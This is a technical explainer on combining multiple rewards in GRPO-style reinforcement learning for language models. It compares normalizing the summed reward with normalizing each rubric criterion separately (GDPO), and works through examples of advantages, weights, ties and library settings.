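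Giving rewards equal influence can also mean that the model learns little. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it started. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a designer who wanted better answers would have gained little. They also warn that equal coefficients can be wrong when goals differ in priority, as with safety and style. Their paper tests language models on only two rewards at a time and has no human evaluation.

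### Measuring the imbalance in the updates

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured how much each of two rewards contributed to the updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward was the share of sampled responses that reached the same final answer, plus a small bonus for format. The other was self-certainty, a measure of how confident the model is in each token it writes. Each reward had a declared weight of 0.5, and each group had seven responses.

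An ablation changed only the order of normalization. With summed normalization, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as that from agreement throughout training. With separate normalization, the two were of similar size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4 percent with summed normalization and fell to 46.5 percent by step 280. With separate normalization, it peaked at 73.0 percent and was still 67.2 percent at step 280.

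The measurement takes the gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of the tokens, and each reward's part of the advantage largely determines the size of that gradient. A ratio of 10 to 20 therefore mostly restates the ratio of the standard deviations, so the measurement is not a fully independent test of the theory. It still confirms that two rewards with equal declared weights can differ this much in real training. If the two rewards were uncorrelated, the agreement reward would have a correlation of only 0.05 to 0.10 with the advantage.

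The accuracy gap also depends on which reward dominated. Summed normalization gave nearly all the weight to self-certainty, and the same model trained on self-certainty alone ended up repeating short templates and solved none of the problems, so this was an especially bad case. Each method was also run only once, and the update sizes probably differed. Joarder and colleagues state that both methods produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, but with weights of 0.5 and uncorrelated rewards, separate normalization without further rescaling gives 0.71. Smaller updates could explain some of the slower decline.

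### When variance is a good guide

If the aim is to raise the average total quickly, it makes sense to give more weight to criteria that some responses meet and others don't. Suppose training could change the log-odds of meeting each criterion independently. A small increase $\varepsilon$ in the log-odds raises the pass rate $p$ by about $p(1-p)\varepsilon$, which is 4.3 times as much at a pass rate of 1/2 as at 1/16. As the policy masters a yes-or-no criterion, that criterion's variance falls and the other criteria get a larger share of the weight.

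Some methods strengthen this effect on purpose. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* describes DIVA, which weights criteria by their variance across responses, and POW3R, which adjusts human weights according to how much the responses differ. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R to direct training towards criteria that the current policy can learn from, while keeping the human weights for evaluation. *RuACT* (2026) tests a simplified version that multiplies each declared weight by 1 + 2p(1−p), where p is the pass rate. The multiplier is 1.5 when half the responses pass and 1 when all pass or all fail. The method then sums the criteria, so variance affects the weights twice, through the multiplier and through the sum. With equal declared weights, a criterion with a pass rate of 1/2 has 2.8 times the effective weight of one with a pass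 rate of 1/16, compared with 2.1 times without the multiplier.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, normalize each reward separately and then weight it by its standard deviation. The two steps cancel, so the result is the centred total divided by $\sum_k w_k\sigma_k$ instead of $\sigma_R$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}$$

The rewards therefore have the same relative weights as in summed normalization. Only the size of the advantages differs, and they shrink most in groups where the rewards conflict. On mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy and length, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 42.2 percent with this method, 39.0 percent with summed normalization and 38.8 percent with separate normalization. The variance-based weights, which Jiang and colleagues credit, can't explain the gain over summed normalization because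 both methods use the same weights. If the gain is not due to chance, smaller updates when rewards conflict are a better explanation.

CompoWorld shifts weight towards unmet criteria by multiplying each declared weight by the failure rate, 1−p, where p is the pass rate. The effective weight is this adjusted weight times the criterion's standard deviation, so it peaks at a pass rate of 1/4 instead of 1/2. A criterion that every response fails still contributes nothing, because its standard deviation is zero.

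High variance is not always a reason to train on a criterion. In the bandit, the variance came from noise. *MatrixReward* (2026) treats a larger spread as a sign that a criterion separates the responses, but not as a sign that the criterion matters for the prompt or adds anything to the other criteria. The method therefore lowers the weight of criteria that correlate with others and combines the result with declared importance. *EvoRubric* (2026), where a model writes the rubrics during training, warns that a criterion can separate responses well and still encode an unsupported requirement.

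A criterion with low variance can still be important. If 15 of 16 medical answers warn about a dangerous drug interaction, that criterion has little variance, but the designer may care most about the one that doesn't. Doubling the criterion's declared weight would give it roughly the same influence as a criterion with the original weight and a pass rate of 1/2. This correction would be right only while the pass rates stayed the same, and declared weights aren't always reliable. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights lowered the share of response groups in the correct order in four settings and made no difference in two.

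## Normalizing each criterion separately, step by step

Scaling each criterion's score before adding it to the others keeps its variance from setting its weight. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published at ICML 2026, does this and changes only how the advantage is calculated. Several training libraries now include it.

### From verdicts to advantages

The algorithm needs the verdicts for every prompt in a batch, the declared weights w, and a small constant eps that prevents division by zero.

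```
for each prompt p in the batch:
    sample G responses from the policy
    for each criterion k:
        c[i,k] = judge's verdict on response i, for i = 1..G
        m = mean of c[1..G, k]
        s = standard deviation of c[1..G, k]
        z[i,k] = (c[i,k] - m) / (s + eps), for i = 1..G
    A[p,i] = sum over k of w[k] * z[i,k], for i = 1..G

M, S = mean and standard deviation of every A[p,i] in the batch
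A_final[p,i] = (A[p,i] - M) / (S + eps)
update the policy, using A_final[p,i] for every token of response i
```

In the limewater group, two of the four responses meet the first criterion. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a pass scores +1 and a failure −1. Only B meets the second criterion, which has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so B's pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With weights of 1, the sums before the batch step are:

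| Response | c1 | c2 | Normalized c1 | Normalized c2 | Separate normalization | Summed normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | +1.73 | +0.73 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.42 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.73 |

B now comes first because it met the rarer criterion. On a yes-or-no criterion, a pass scores higher than a failure by 1 divided by the criterion's standard deviation. That gap is 2.00 for the first criterion and 2.31 for the second, so B leads A and C by 0.31. A criterion that three of the four responses met would also have a gap of 2.31, because its standard deviation is the same as the second criterion's.

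Liu and colleagues' reference code computes the standard deviation with G−1, which changes the four advantages to 0.37, 0.63, 0.37 and −1.37. The choice has almost no effect on the final result, because the batch step divides out any factor that all groups share.

### Rescaling over the whole batch

Without the batch step, the spread of the advantages would grow with the number of criteria. If K criteria are uncorrelated and have weights of 1, the sum of their normalized scores has a standard deviation of √K, which is 1.4 for two criteria and 3.2 for ten. If the criteria always agree, the standard deviation is K. Advantages multiply the gradient, so adding criteria would enlarge the updates. Liu and colleagues therefore divide by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the batch, which keeps their spread at 1.

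The growth matters less with Adam, an optimizer commonly used to train language models. Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size, so a constant factor in the advantages mostly cancels. The scale still matters if the objective includes a term of fixed size, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model, or if the spread changes between batches.

The batch step also makes a prompt's advantages depend on the other prompts. Suppose the limewater group shares a batch with another group of four, where two responses meet both of their criteria and two meet neither. Before this step, the other group's advantages are +2 and −2. The batch has a standard deviation of 1.56, and the limewater advantages become 0.27, 0.47, 0.27 and −1.01. If all four responses in the other group had received the same verdicts, the standard deviation would be 0.65 and the limewater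 advantages would be 0.65, 1.13, 0.65 and −2.43. These are 2.4 times as large, although the limewater verdicts are the same in both cases.

In a large batch, such as the batches of 512 that Liu and colleagues used, no single prompt has this much effect. But the effect doesn't average out when many groups stop producing differences at the same time. If only a quarter of the groups in a batch contain any differences, the batch step makes those groups' advantages twice as large as they would be if every group did. Updates therefore stay large late in training, even when few prompts still provide a learning signal.

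Subtracting the batch mean has no effect in the published formula. Each criterion's normalized values average zero within their group, so the weighted sums do too, and the batch mean is already zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the batch step by removing it. They report in an appendix, with training curves, that runs without the step occasionally failed to converge, but they don't give the number of failures or explain them. Their experiments used only two or three rewards, so the growth of advantages with the number of rewards is unlikely to be the whole cause. MO-GRPO, which has no batch step, still trained successfully on two rewards. The ablation is a reason to keep the step, but it is weak evidence that separate normalization needs it.

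### The policy update

GDPO passes its advantages to the same clipped update as GRPO. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* gives the quantity that training maximizes for each token, here without the optional penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20 percent when the response's advantage is positive, or to lower it by more than 20 percent when the advantage is negative. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping matters only when the policy takes several steps on the same batch. In their tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues split each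 batch of 512 into minibatches of 128.

The clip limits the change in a token's probability but not the size of the advantage. Under summed normalization, no advantage can exceed √(G−1) in size, which is 3.87 in a group of 16. GDPO has no such limit. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is empty and fails all ten criteria, while the other 15 meet every one. Each failure scores −3.87, so the sum is −38.7. If the sums across a large batch have a standard deviation of 3.2, the final advantage is about −12, three times as large as under summed normalization. NVIDIA's training library, NeMo RL, can clamp advantages to a chosen range, but *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* leaves the bounds unset by default.

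A response's influence on the update also depends on how the software averages over tokens. NVIDIA's walkthrough compares a response of 10 tokens with one of 1,000. If every token has the same value and is weighted equally, the long response accounts for about 99 percent of the update. If the software first averages within each response, each response accounts for half. GDPO's published objective averages within each response, but the mathematics experiments weighted every token equally.

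### Libraries and early users

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, supports both orders of calculation. According to the *TRL documentation*, the setting `multi_objective_aggregation` defaults to `sum_then_normalize`, so anyone who gives TRL several reward functions without changing this setting is using summed normalization. Changing it to `normalize_then_sum` selects GDPO, including the batch step. Each reward has a weight of 1 unless the user sets another, and each prompt gets eight responses.

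In verl, an open-source library from ByteDance, the user selects the `gdpo` estimator and lists the reward components by name. The weights again default to 1. An older version of verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide lists the default estimator as `gae`, which uses a critic, so users have to choose separate normalization explicitly here too. If they use an option inherited from GRPO to turn off division by the standard deviation, `gdpo` only centres each criterion. This gives the same result as centring the total, and the batch step then rescales the result.

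verl's batch step differs from the published formula in taking the mean and standard deviation over tokens, so long responses count for more. The batch mean is then no longer zero if long responses tend to have higher or lower advantages than short ones. Suppose D is 300 tokens long and A, B and C are 100 tokens each. The batch also contains a second group of four 100-token responses with identical verdicts. The token average is −0.32, and subtracting it gives every response in the second group an advantage of +0.37, although the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of them. An equal push on all responses to a prompt cancels out on average, so this mainly adds noise.

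NVIDIA announced support for GDPO in NeMo RL on March 12, 2026, with an example configuration for mathematics. At that time, GDPO did not fully work with NeMo-Gym, NVIDIA's collection of training environments. NeMo RL's general GRPO settings default to 16 responses per prompt and a baseline that leaves out the response being scored.

Two training methods from 2026, LightningRL and one by Joarder and colleagues, already normalize each reward separately. Both use the same rewards for every prompt, as do Liu and colleagues' experiments. Rubrics are harder to normalize this way because their criteria usually change from prompt to prompt.

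### Criteria that change with the prompt

Mathematically, separate normalization allows the criteria to differ between prompts, because the responses to a prompt share a rubric and each criterion's mean and standard deviation come from that group alone. But verl requires one fixed list of reward names and stops with an error if a listed component is missing from the batch.

One solution is to use numbered slots, where slot 1 holds the first criterion of the prompt's rubric, slot 2 the second, and so on up to the length of the longest rubric. If a rubric is shorter, its remaining slots get a constant score, which normalizes to zero. TRL can work the same way because it passes the dataset's columns to each reward function, so the function for slot 3 can look up the prompt's third criterion. TRL also runs asynchronous reward functions at the same time, which helps when each one waits for a judge.

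Slots don't let weights vary by prompt, because both libraries attach one weight to each reward component for the whole run. The third criterion, for example, gets the same weight in every rubric. Multiplying the verdict by its declared weight inside the reward function doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. A developer can reserve some slots for essential criteria and others for optional ones, or change the code to accept a separate set of weights for each prompt.

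Rubric length causes another imbalance. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used have 7 to 20 items. If all the criteria are active, uncorrelated and equally weighted, the sums have a standard deviation of 4.5 for the longest rubric and 2.6 for the shortest. The batch step divides both by the same number, so the advantages for the prompt with 20 criteria remain 1.7 times as large as those for the prompt with 7. Dividing each sum by its number of criteria reverses the imbalance, making the shortest rubric's advantages 1.7 times as large as the longest's. Dividing by the square root of the number of criteria makes the two equal only if the criteria are uncorrelated.

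In practice, the number of active criteria matters more than the length of the rubric. If every response meets 18 of a prompt's 20 criteria, the prompt behaves like one with only two criteria.

### Missing verdicts and unanimous ones

A score is sometimes missing because the software can't read the judge's reply or because the criterion doesn't apply to that response. Liu and colleagues' reference code replaces missing scores with zero before normalizing. This is harmless when every score in the group is missing, since the criterion then contributes nothing. But suppose seven of eight responses meet a criterion and the judge's reply for the eighth is unreadable. The code treats the eighth as a failure and gives it −2.65 on that criterion, while the others get +0.38. If the code left the missing score out of the mean and standard deviation, the seven remaining scores would be equal and the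 criterion would have no effect.

Zero can also be the best score or the middle one. If a criterion describes an error and has a negative weight, as some in Rezaei and colleagues' rubrics do, a missing verdict counts as avoiding the error. The correctness reward in GDPO's tool-calling experiments runs from −3 to 3, so zero is the middle of the scale. Summed normalization has the same problem in Liu and colleagues' comparison code, which effectively counts missing scores as zero by skipping them when adding.

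A group whose responses all score the same on every criterion contributes nothing to the update, so some training systems discard such groups and sample more prompts. The filter has to compare scores on each criterion, not just the totals. Suppose two responses meet only the first of three criteria, a third response meets only the second, and a fourth meets only the third. Every total is 1, so a filter based on totals would discard the group. Normalizing each criterion separately would give the two responses that meet the first criterion an advantage of −0.15 each and the other two +0.15 each.

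The constant in the denominator is 0.0001 in Liu and colleagues' code and 0.000001 in verl. The difference doesn't matter in practice for yes-or-no verdicts, because an active criterion's standard deviation is at least 0.24 in a group of 16. But scores based on a judge's probabilities can be much closer together. If a judge is almost certain that every response passes, the scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.0005. Normalization raises this to 0.83 with the larger constant and almost exactly 1 with the smaller one, so the criterion has nearly the same influence as one that splits the group in half. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the normalized standard deviation to 0.005, but it would also reduce that of an evenly split yes-or-no criterion to 0.83.

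### How group size limits the estimate

The first step computes each mean and standard deviation from one group of responses. Liu and colleagues used four responses per prompt for tool calling and 16 for mathematics. With four responses, the standard deviation of an active yes-or-no criterion can only be 0.50, if two responses pass, or 0.43, if one or three do.

B's lead in the limewater group could therefore be due to chance. Suppose the policy meets each of two criteria half the time, independently of the other. In 37.5 percent of groups of four, both criteria are active but have different standard deviations, so a pass on one is worth 15 percent more than a pass on the other, even though the criteria are equally hard. In about four out of five groups of 16, between 6 and 10 responses pass a given criterion, and within that range the value of a pass varies by only 3 percent.

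Small groups also can't show how rare a pass is. The only response to meet a criterion scores +1.73 in a group of four, whether the policy's true pass rate is 1 in 4 or 1 in 100. Larger groups give steadier estimates but let a single verdict have more influence, since the only pass in a group of 16 scores +3.87.

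## What separate normalization keeps and what it still merges

Separate normalization still ends with one number per response, and any rule that turns several scores into one number gives some different sets of scores the same result. Algebra shows which ones. Every response in a group shares the same standard deviation $\sigma_k$ on criterion k, so dividing the scores by $\sigma_k$ has the same effect as dividing the criterion's weight:

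$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{c_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(c_k)}{\sigma_k} = S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S), \qquad S_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,c_{ik}$$

Within a group, separate normalization is a centred weighted sum, as in Dr. GRPO, but with weights $w_k/\sigma_k$ instead of $w_k$. In the limewater group, these weights are 2.00 and 2.31, and the centred sum gives the same four advantages as normalizing each criterion separately.

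A designer who knew the standard deviations could get the same advantages by changing the weights by hand. Separate normalization makes this change automatically for each group. GDPO's batch step then multiplies all the advantages by a common factor, so it neither creates nor breaks ties.

### Where the ties move

Changing the weights breaks some ties and creates others. Suppose only one response in a group of 16 meets a certain criterion, while six responses meet each of two other criteria. The standard deviation is 0.242 for the rare criterion and exactly twice that, 0.484, for each of the others. If the declared weights are equal, separate normalization therefore gives the same advantage to a response that meets only the rare criterion and one that meets only the other two. Summed normalization would separate them because their totals are 1 and 2.

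Separate normalization still leaves many of the ties that a summed reward produces. A yes-or-no criterion's standard deviation depends only on how many responses meet it, and is the same for 3 passes in 16 as for 13. A group of 16 therefore allows only eight different nonzero standard deviations. If nine or more equally weighted criteria are active, at least two must have the same standard deviation, and two responses that differ only in which of those two criteria they meet will tie. In groups of eight, this happens with five or more active criteria.

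The shift is easier to see with continuous scores. The table adds advantages, before the batch step, to the captioning example from Ye and colleagues. P and Q are their two responses, and R is the response that scores 0.5 on both rewards.

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Total | Summed normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 | +1.41 | +0.031 |
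| Q | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 | −0.71 | +0.032 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.063 |

Summed normalization gives Q and R the same advantage. Separate normalization gives them different advantages, but it gives P and Q almost the same one, although P has the higher total. It also keeps all the advantages in the group close to zero, because each response's strength on one reward offsets its weakness on the other. Summed normalization scales up the gap of 0.05 between the totals until the advantages are as spread out as in any other group.

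A designer might prefer R because it is the only balanced response, but no positive weights can rank it first. A nearly equal mix of P and Q averages 0.50 on reward 1, the same as R, and 0.53 on reward 2, which is higher than R. At least one of P and Q must therefore have a higher weighted sum than R, whatever the weights. Dividing by standard deviations only changes the weights, so rewarding balance requires a rule other than a sum.

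### Equal totals with unequal advantages

The proof that Ye and colleagues give for continuous scores may seem to contradict the claim that separate normalization is only a weighted sum. They hold the other responses fixed and change the scores of one. Under summed normalization, the changed response's advantage depends only on its total. Under separate normalization, the advantage is

$$A_1 = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(r_{1k})$$

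where $r_{1k}$ is the response's score on reward k and $f_k$ is a curve that depends on the other responses' scores on that reward. Each reward has its own curve, so moving points from one reward to another generally changes the advantage even when the total stays the same.

Varying R's two scores while keeping their total at 1.00 confirms this. Under separate normalization, R's advantage is −0.086 at scores of 0.3 and 0.7, −0.020 at 0.7 and 0.3, and +0.015 at 1 and 0. Summed normalization gives R an advantage of −0.71 in all three cases.

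The proof and the weighted-sum formula are compatible because they compare different things. The formula compares responses in the same group, where the standard deviations are fixed, so scores that give equal advantages lie on a straight line. The proof compares different possible scores for one response. Changing those scores changes the standard deviations and therefore the weights, so the scores that give equal advantages lie on a curve. Infinitely many pairs of scores still share an advantage, since a continuous function can't give every pair a different value. The proof shows that equal totals can produce different advantages, but not that different scores always do.

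The proof also assumes a group of at least three responses. In a group of two, a criterion's normalized scores are +1 and −1 whenever its raw scores differ, however large the difference.

### Three responses that stay tied

Responses that meet different criteria can also stay tied under separate normalization. Take a group of three responses and two yes-or-no rewards. Two responses meet only the first reward and one meets only the second, so $r_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,0,1)$. All three totals are 1, and summed normalization gives every response an advantage of zero. With equal weights, separate normalization gives:

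| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Normalized r₁ | Normalized r₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |

Each reward's own advantages are non-zero, but they cancel exactly in the sum, and the batch step can't restore them. NVIDIA's *DLER GDPO*, the project page for the method, notes that this step doesn't change the number of distinct advantages.

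The same cancellation occurs in groups of any size and with continuous scores. If two equally weighted scores add up to the same total for every response, each score is that total minus the other. The scores then have the same standard deviation, and their normalized values are equal in size and opposite in sign. With two equally weighted criteria, separate normalization therefore still gives every response a combined advantage of zero when the group's totals are all equal.

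Separate normalization does no better in this example with unequal weights either. If the first reward has weight 2 and the second has weight 1, the totals are 2, 2 and 1, and both methods give advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. When all responses in a group have the same total, separate normalization can give them non-zero advantages, but with yes-or-no criteria this requires at least three criteria. In the earlier group of four, for example, each response meets one of three criteria and the advantages are ±0.15. With continuous scores and unequal weights, two criteria can be enough. If the weights are 2 and 1, responses that score (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) both total 1, but separate normalization gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

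### The objective behind each order

The ties concern single groups. Over many groups, the average update shows what each order of calculation trains the policy to do.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt meets criterion k. In a very large group, passing gives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p_k)/p_k}$ and failing gives $-\sqrt{p_k/(1-p_k)}$. *SPPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for long reasoning tasks, derives both expressions for a single pass-or-fail reward.

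Ge and colleagues show that, for one such reward, the average normalized update equals the gradient of the success probability divided by the reward's standard deviation. Adding up the criteria gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\nabla_\theta p_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k 2\,w_k \arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

The last step works because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The result assumes that the current policy generated the responses, that no clipping occurs and that the update does not divide by response length. Correlations between criteria don't affect the result, since each criterion contributes its own term.

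For summed normalization, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma_R}\,\nabla_\theta \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The sum on the right is the rubric's average total score. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes the length of the update for that prompt but not its direction. Summed normalization therefore pushes the policy towards a higher expected score under the declared weights, whereas separate normalization pushes it towards a higher sum of arcsines.

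For a single reward, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common training methods maximize different functions of the probability of a correct answer. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the probability itself, GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of its square root, and training only on correct samples maximizes approximately its logarithm.

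The arcsine is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a criterion's pass rate from 1 to 2 percent or from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.083 to the objective, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.020. Separate normalization thus gives more weight to progress on criteria that the policy almost never or almost always meets. A logarithm would give extra weight only to criteria the policy rarely meets.

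As a result, training can favor a policy with a lower average score. Suppose a change to the policy raises one criterion's pass rate from 90 to 100 percent and lowers another's from 50 to 35 percent. If both criteria have a weight of 1, the average number of criteria met falls by 0.05, but the arcsine objective rises by 0.34.

Separate normalization can also favor one policy over another when both have the same declared total. Suppose a one-sentence answer has room for only one of three facts, and each fact is a criterion with weight 1. Every such answer scores 1. The arcsine objective is 3.14 if the policy always gives the same fact and 3.69 if it gives each fact a third of the time, so training encourages variety. With only two facts, the objective is 3.14 for any mixture, because $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$ is always $\pi/2$. The same cancellation occurs in the three-response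 example.

### Why the choice matters more for rubrics

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain probability. With one question and one reward, all of them have the same best policy, because a higher success probability always means a higher objective. With many questions, a policy flexible enough to answer them all correctly would maximize every objective. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

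The argument carries over to rubrics only if a response can meet every criterion. Normalizing before summing and normalizing after summing then have the same ideal policy, one with every pass rate at 100 percent, and differ only in how training reaches it. If criteria conflict, as brevity and completeness may, improving on one means doing worse on another, and the two objectives can have different optimal tradeoffs even on a single prompt. A model with limited capacity can face similar tradeoffs between criteria that don't conflict in principle.

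The theoretical defence of dividing by the standard deviation is also weaker for separate normalization. Ge and colleagues argue that, with a single reward, the division adapts the step size to each prompt. By analogy, separate normalization would give each criterion its own step size. But their convergence proof for GRPO assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, meaning that a step to improve one prompt doesn't affect the others, which was nearly true in their experiments. This doesn't carry over to criteria on the same prompt, because they apply to the same responses. An update that makes the policy more likely to mention limewater may also change how often it names calcium carbonate. Ge and colleagues also assume that each question has one correct answer, which doesn't fit rubrics because many different responses can meet a criterion.

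### How small groups weaken the preference

The arcsine formula describes very large groups. Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for a group of limited size. Suppose s of the other G−1 responses meet a criterion. The response in question then receives an advantage of $b_s$ if it passes and $a_s$ if it fails. Averaging the gap over all possible values of s gives the slope of the objective at pass rate p:

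$$h_G'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

Under separate normalization, each criterion's scores depend only on its own column of verdicts, so the full objective is $\sum_k w_k h_G(p_k)$. The table gives the slope, which is how strongly the average update favors a higher pass rate. These values leave out the small constant in the denominator.

| Pass rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Very large groups |
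|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 1.70 | 3.15 | 4.13 |
| 1/100 | 1.73 | 3.73 | 10.05 |

In very large groups, a criterion with a pass rate of 1 percent gets five times the weight of one with a pass rate of 50 percent. In groups of 16 it gets less than twice the weight, and in groups of four only 7 percent more. Smaller groups more often contain no pass on a rare criterion, and such groups add nothing to the average. In the agent tasks that *Self-Retrospection Distillation* studied, all responses received the same reward in 37 to 98 percent of groups, depending on model size.

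In the trade described above, one criterion rises from 90 to 100 percent and another falls from 50 to 35. This trade raises the objective by 0.34 in very large groups but by only 0.04 in groups of 16. In groups of four it lowers the objective by 0.07, so separate normalization would discourage the trade, as the declared total does.

Increasing the constant in the denominator has a similar effect. Davis and Recht find that a larger constant brings the objective closer to the plain probability. With several criteria, a larger constant moves the objective back towards the declared weighted sum, though for yes-or-no verdicts the constant must be much larger than those in common use.

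### When one criterion outranks two

In groups of 16, the new weights can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose there is one rare criterion, which only response X meets, and two common criteria, each met by eight responses. X meets neither common criterion, and response Y meets both. All declared weights are 1, so the summed reward is 1 for X and 2 for Y. With separate normalization, meeting the rare criterion raises a response's advantage by $16/\sqrt{15}$, or 4.13, while meeting both common criteria raises it by 2.00 each, or 4.00 together. Before the batch step, X's advantage is therefore 1.87 and Y's is 1.74.

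Y has twice as many points as X, so summed normalization always ranks Y higher. If four responses meet both common criteria, eight meet one and four meet neither, summed normalization gives X an advantage of −0.09 and Y an advantage of +1.42. In this case, training with summed normalization slightly discourages X, while training with separate normalization reinforces X more strongly than Y.

Sixteen is the smallest even group size at which one criterion can outweigh two that half the responses meet. In groups of eight, the rarest active criterion is worth 3.02, while the pair is worth 4.00. In groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, the rarest active criterion is worth 8.06 and outweighs four criteria that half the responses meet.

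The same reversal applies to rare failures, because a criterion that 15 of 16 responses meet is also worth 4.13. A response that fails only this criterion ranks below one that meets it but fails both common ones. A designer would probably want this ranking for the drug-interaction warning discussed earlier if the other two criteria concerned style. But the designer could express that preference directly with a higher declared weight, which would still apply when more responses left the warning out.

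The reversal is easier to justify for a rare success if the designer uses equal weights to mean that the policy should eventually meet every criterion. If only 1 response in 16 shows a hard skill, the next group of 16 has a 36 percent chance of containing no example of it. Strongly reinforcing the example now may help the policy keep the skill, while almost every later group will contain more responses that meet the common criteria. A designer who uses equal weights to mean that two easy points are better than one hard point would not want the reversal.

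A rare criterion also provides few successes to learn from. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO's update for a pass-or-fail reward and finds that it rises with the number of successes in the group. With a single success, the part of the update that comes from successful responses depends entirely on that sample. Separate normalization gives a pass its largest advantage in this case, so a mistaken verdict also distorts the update more. The advantage reinforces every token of X, including those unrelated to the rare criterion, unless the training system applies each criterion's advantage only to the relevant tokens.

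A third response can also change the order of X and Y, which few designers would want. If one more response in the group of 16 meets the rare criterion, that criterion's value falls from 4.13 to 3.02. X's advantage drops to 0.65 and Y's is 1.62, so Y now ranks above X, even though both responses and their verdicts are the same as before.

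## How importance weights act before and after normalization

A designer who wants one criterion to count more than another can give it a higher declared weight. The training code can multiply each verdict by its criterion's weight before or after normalization. If each criterion is normalized separately, multiplying before normalization has no effect.

### Weights that cancel

Multiplying every verdict on a criterion by a positive weight $w_k$ also multiplies the criterion's mean and standard deviation by $w_k$:

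$$\frac{w_k c_{ik} - w_k\,\mathrm{mean}(c_k)}{w_k\,\sigma_k} = \frac{c_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(c_k)}{\sigma_k}$$

A negative weight reverses the sign of the normalized score, but its size cancels in the same way, so an error worth minus nine points counts no more than one worth minus one.

Suppose the limewater observation is Essential, with the weight of 1.0 that Gunjal and colleagues used, and the calcium carbonate is Optional, with 0.3. Before GDPO's batch step, the four responses get these advantages:

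| Weights applied | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalization | +0.42 | +0.73 | +0.42 | −1.58 |
| After normalization | +0.83 | −0.48 | +0.83 | −1.17 |

The first row is the same as for a rubric without weights, so B ranks first even though it missed the essential criterion. In the second row, the update makes B less likely. Summed normalization also preserves the difference in weights, because it divides only the total. With the same weights, it gives B −0.63.

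Liu and colleagues apply the weights after normalization. *RVPO* (2026), which introduces a risk-sensitive training method, multiplies the raw verdicts by the weights before normalization and acknowledges that normalization then cancels the weights' effect.

Lower weights on style criteria can keep style from outweighing correctness, but only if normalization doesn't cancel them. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

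Summed normalization can also cancel a weight when only one criterion is active. Suppose all responses to a prompt meet the essential criteria and differ only on an optional one with a weight of 0.3. Dividing the totals by their spread removes that weight, so the group's advantages are as large as those of a group that differs on an essential criterion. GDPO keeps the optional criterion's advantages at 0.3 of full size before the batch step. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), which also normalizes each criterion separately, explicitly keeps the remaining criteria's weights unchanged when some criteria become inactive.

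### Lowering the weight on brevity

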